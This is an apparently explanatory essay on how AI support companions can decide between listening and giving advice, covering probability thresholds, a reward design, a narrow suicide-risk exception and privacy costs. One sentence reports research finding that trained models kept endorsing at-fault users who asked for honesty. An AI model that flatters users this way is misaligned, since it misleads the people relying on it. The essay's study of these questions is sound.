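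Some users may find it easier to choose between characters than to adjust settings. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people a tool for building their own support chatbots and studied what they made over a week. Participants made some chatbots to rely on emotionally and others to help them confront stressful situations or reflect on themselves. Opening one chatbot instead of another is much like making a request, because the user makes the choice at the moment they need support.

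### Three ways to combine requests with inference

The simplest design asks. Cao and colleagues recommend that when it's unclear what support someone wants, a chatbot should ask whether they want listening or advice, without seeking more sensitive details. They haven't tested this. A question takes effort to answer, and an upset person may answer it wrongly. If the cost of asking is measured as a fraction of the harm done by the wrong kind of support, asking is worthwhile when

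chance of guessing wrong > chance the answer is wrong + cost of asking

Suppose that users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, and that asking a question carries a penalty of 0.15, where being wrong carries a penalty of 1. The companion should ask the user only when its guess has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If someone is so upset that their answer would be wrong 35% of the time, the threshold rises to 50%. With only two options, the companion's best guess has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so it should guess rather than ask.

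Another design uses the setting as a starting estimate and updates it based on the conversation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users who set warmth to More want comfort rather than practical help in 70% of stressful conversations, or odds of 7 to 3. The user then mentions a meeting at nine, and people who want practical help are twice as likely to mention something like that as people who want comfort. The odds become 7 to 6, or a 54% chance that the user wants comfort.

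The third design gives priority to the user's current request, with an exception for safety. It uses the setting and the inference only for what the request doesn't specify.

The table follows one conversation through all three designs.

| What the user writes | Ask when unsure | Update an estimate | Let the request prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've ruined the client report and my manager wants me at nine." | Asks whether they want listening or advice | 54% comfort, so sympathises and offers help | Has no request yet, so follows the warmth setting |
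| "Just listen. I feel sick." | Listens | 96% comfort, so listens | Listens |
| "Stop giving me advice", after a reply that ended "try to get some sleep" | Drops all suggestions | Keeps its estimate but drops suggestions | Drops all suggestions |
| "OK, what do I say at nine?" | Answers, unless it wrongly treats this as unclear | 70% comfort, so sympathises again | Suggests an opening sentence |

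The estimate rises to 96% because the calculation assumes that people who want comfort are 20 times as likely to write "just listen". The correction doesn't change the estimate, because the companion already knew the user wanted comfort but misjudged what counts as advice. A system that records only whether the user wants comfort would learn nothing from the correction.

The last row shows a worse problem. Even if people who want practical help are ten times as likely to ask what to say as people who want comfort, the earlier request still outweighs the question, because the user's need is fixed in the calculation. The companion therefore keeps sympathising with someone who has asked for help. If it returned to its starting odds before reading the question, the chance that the user wanted comfort would fall to 19%. But it would still have to remember the correction, so that it answered the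 question without adding tips about sleep.

Always following the current request avoids this mistake without any arithmetic, but it doesn't help with the first message, when the user hasn't made a request. A sensible companion would probably combine the designs by following a clear request, using its estimate when there isn't one, and asking when the estimate is close to even.

A developer could build the same priority into training:

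reward = request followed (0 or 1) × fit with the inferred need (0 to 1)

If a user says "just listen", a reply full of useful suggestions might score 0.9 for fit and still get no reward, while a patient reply that scores 0.6 for fit would get a reward of 0.6. An LLM judge should be able to tell fairly easily whether a reply gives practical advice, because Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed well on that question. Adding a request to a trained model's instructions may not be enough. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained models with validation-seeking users, and those models kept endorsing people who were at fault even when those people asked for honesty.

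### When a request should give way

Suppose the user has asked the companion to listen, and then writes that it would be easier not to wake up tomorrow. The companion should ask directly whether they are thinking of suicide and help them reach someone who can be with them or talk to them now. Their earlier request probably wasn't about this situation, and they could die if the companion waits for permission.

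The safety exception has to be narrow. If "safety" includes anything that might be bad for the user, the companion can override any request, and the rule no longer protects users. Danger to life, violence and medical emergencies would qualify. A rash plan to resign before the meeting wouldn't, but the companion could still say it has a concern and ask whether the user wants to hear it. The user then decides, and can't blame the companion for keeping quiet.

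Asking a companion to listen is different from asking it to agree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes venting as open-ended disclosure by people who want release and acknowledgement, and cites evidence that its emotional effects depend on the response they get. The companion can acknowledge that a user is furious with their manager without confirming that the manager is out to get them. If the user asks whether the manager really is out to get them, the answer shouldn't depend on the companion's warmth setting.

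### What inference costs in privacy

A companion can follow the request "just listen" without knowing anything else about the user, but it may need weeks of conversations about their job, sleep and relationships to infer that they want this. The inference also creates new sensitive information, a guess about the user's emotional state, which may be wrong and which the user may never see. If the developer uses the conversations to train a reward model, the developer also has a reason to keep them.

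Empathetic replies make people more willing to share this material. Almost all the people Cao and colleagues interviewed said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had described grief or trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. A few assumed that an empathetic chatbot's developer would take better care of their data, although a kind tone is no evidence of that. One participant contrasted chatbots with healthcare professionals, who must by law keep what patients tell them confidential, and worried that companies would train other models on the conversations.

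Recent legislation requires AI companions to tell users periodically that they aren't talking to a human. Cao and colleagues doubt that such reminders solve the privacy problem. Almost all their participants already regarded AI empathy as a programmed imitation but still disclosed sensitive details because the chatbot seemed to understand them and gave useful advice.

Stored disclosures can also make replies worse. One participant had asked a chatbot about grief after their father died. Later, when they wanted a quick answer to something else, the earlier conversation could make the chatbot respond with empathy they didn't want. Participants asked for control over where a chatbot reuses what they have said, automatic deletion, and independent checks that companies delete the data.

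How much a companion needs to know depends on the kind of support the user wants. Someone who wants validation has usually said enough, but the companion may need to ask more questions before giving tailored advice. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that a chatbot explain why it needs a detail, let the user refuse, and offer to continue with less specific information. They also suggest that auditors check whether chatbots keep probing after a user declines. For the user with the client report, the companion could ask what the manager already knows before suggesting what to say at nine. It wouldn't need to ask about the user's childhood, even if the answer would improve its estimate of how they handle criticism.
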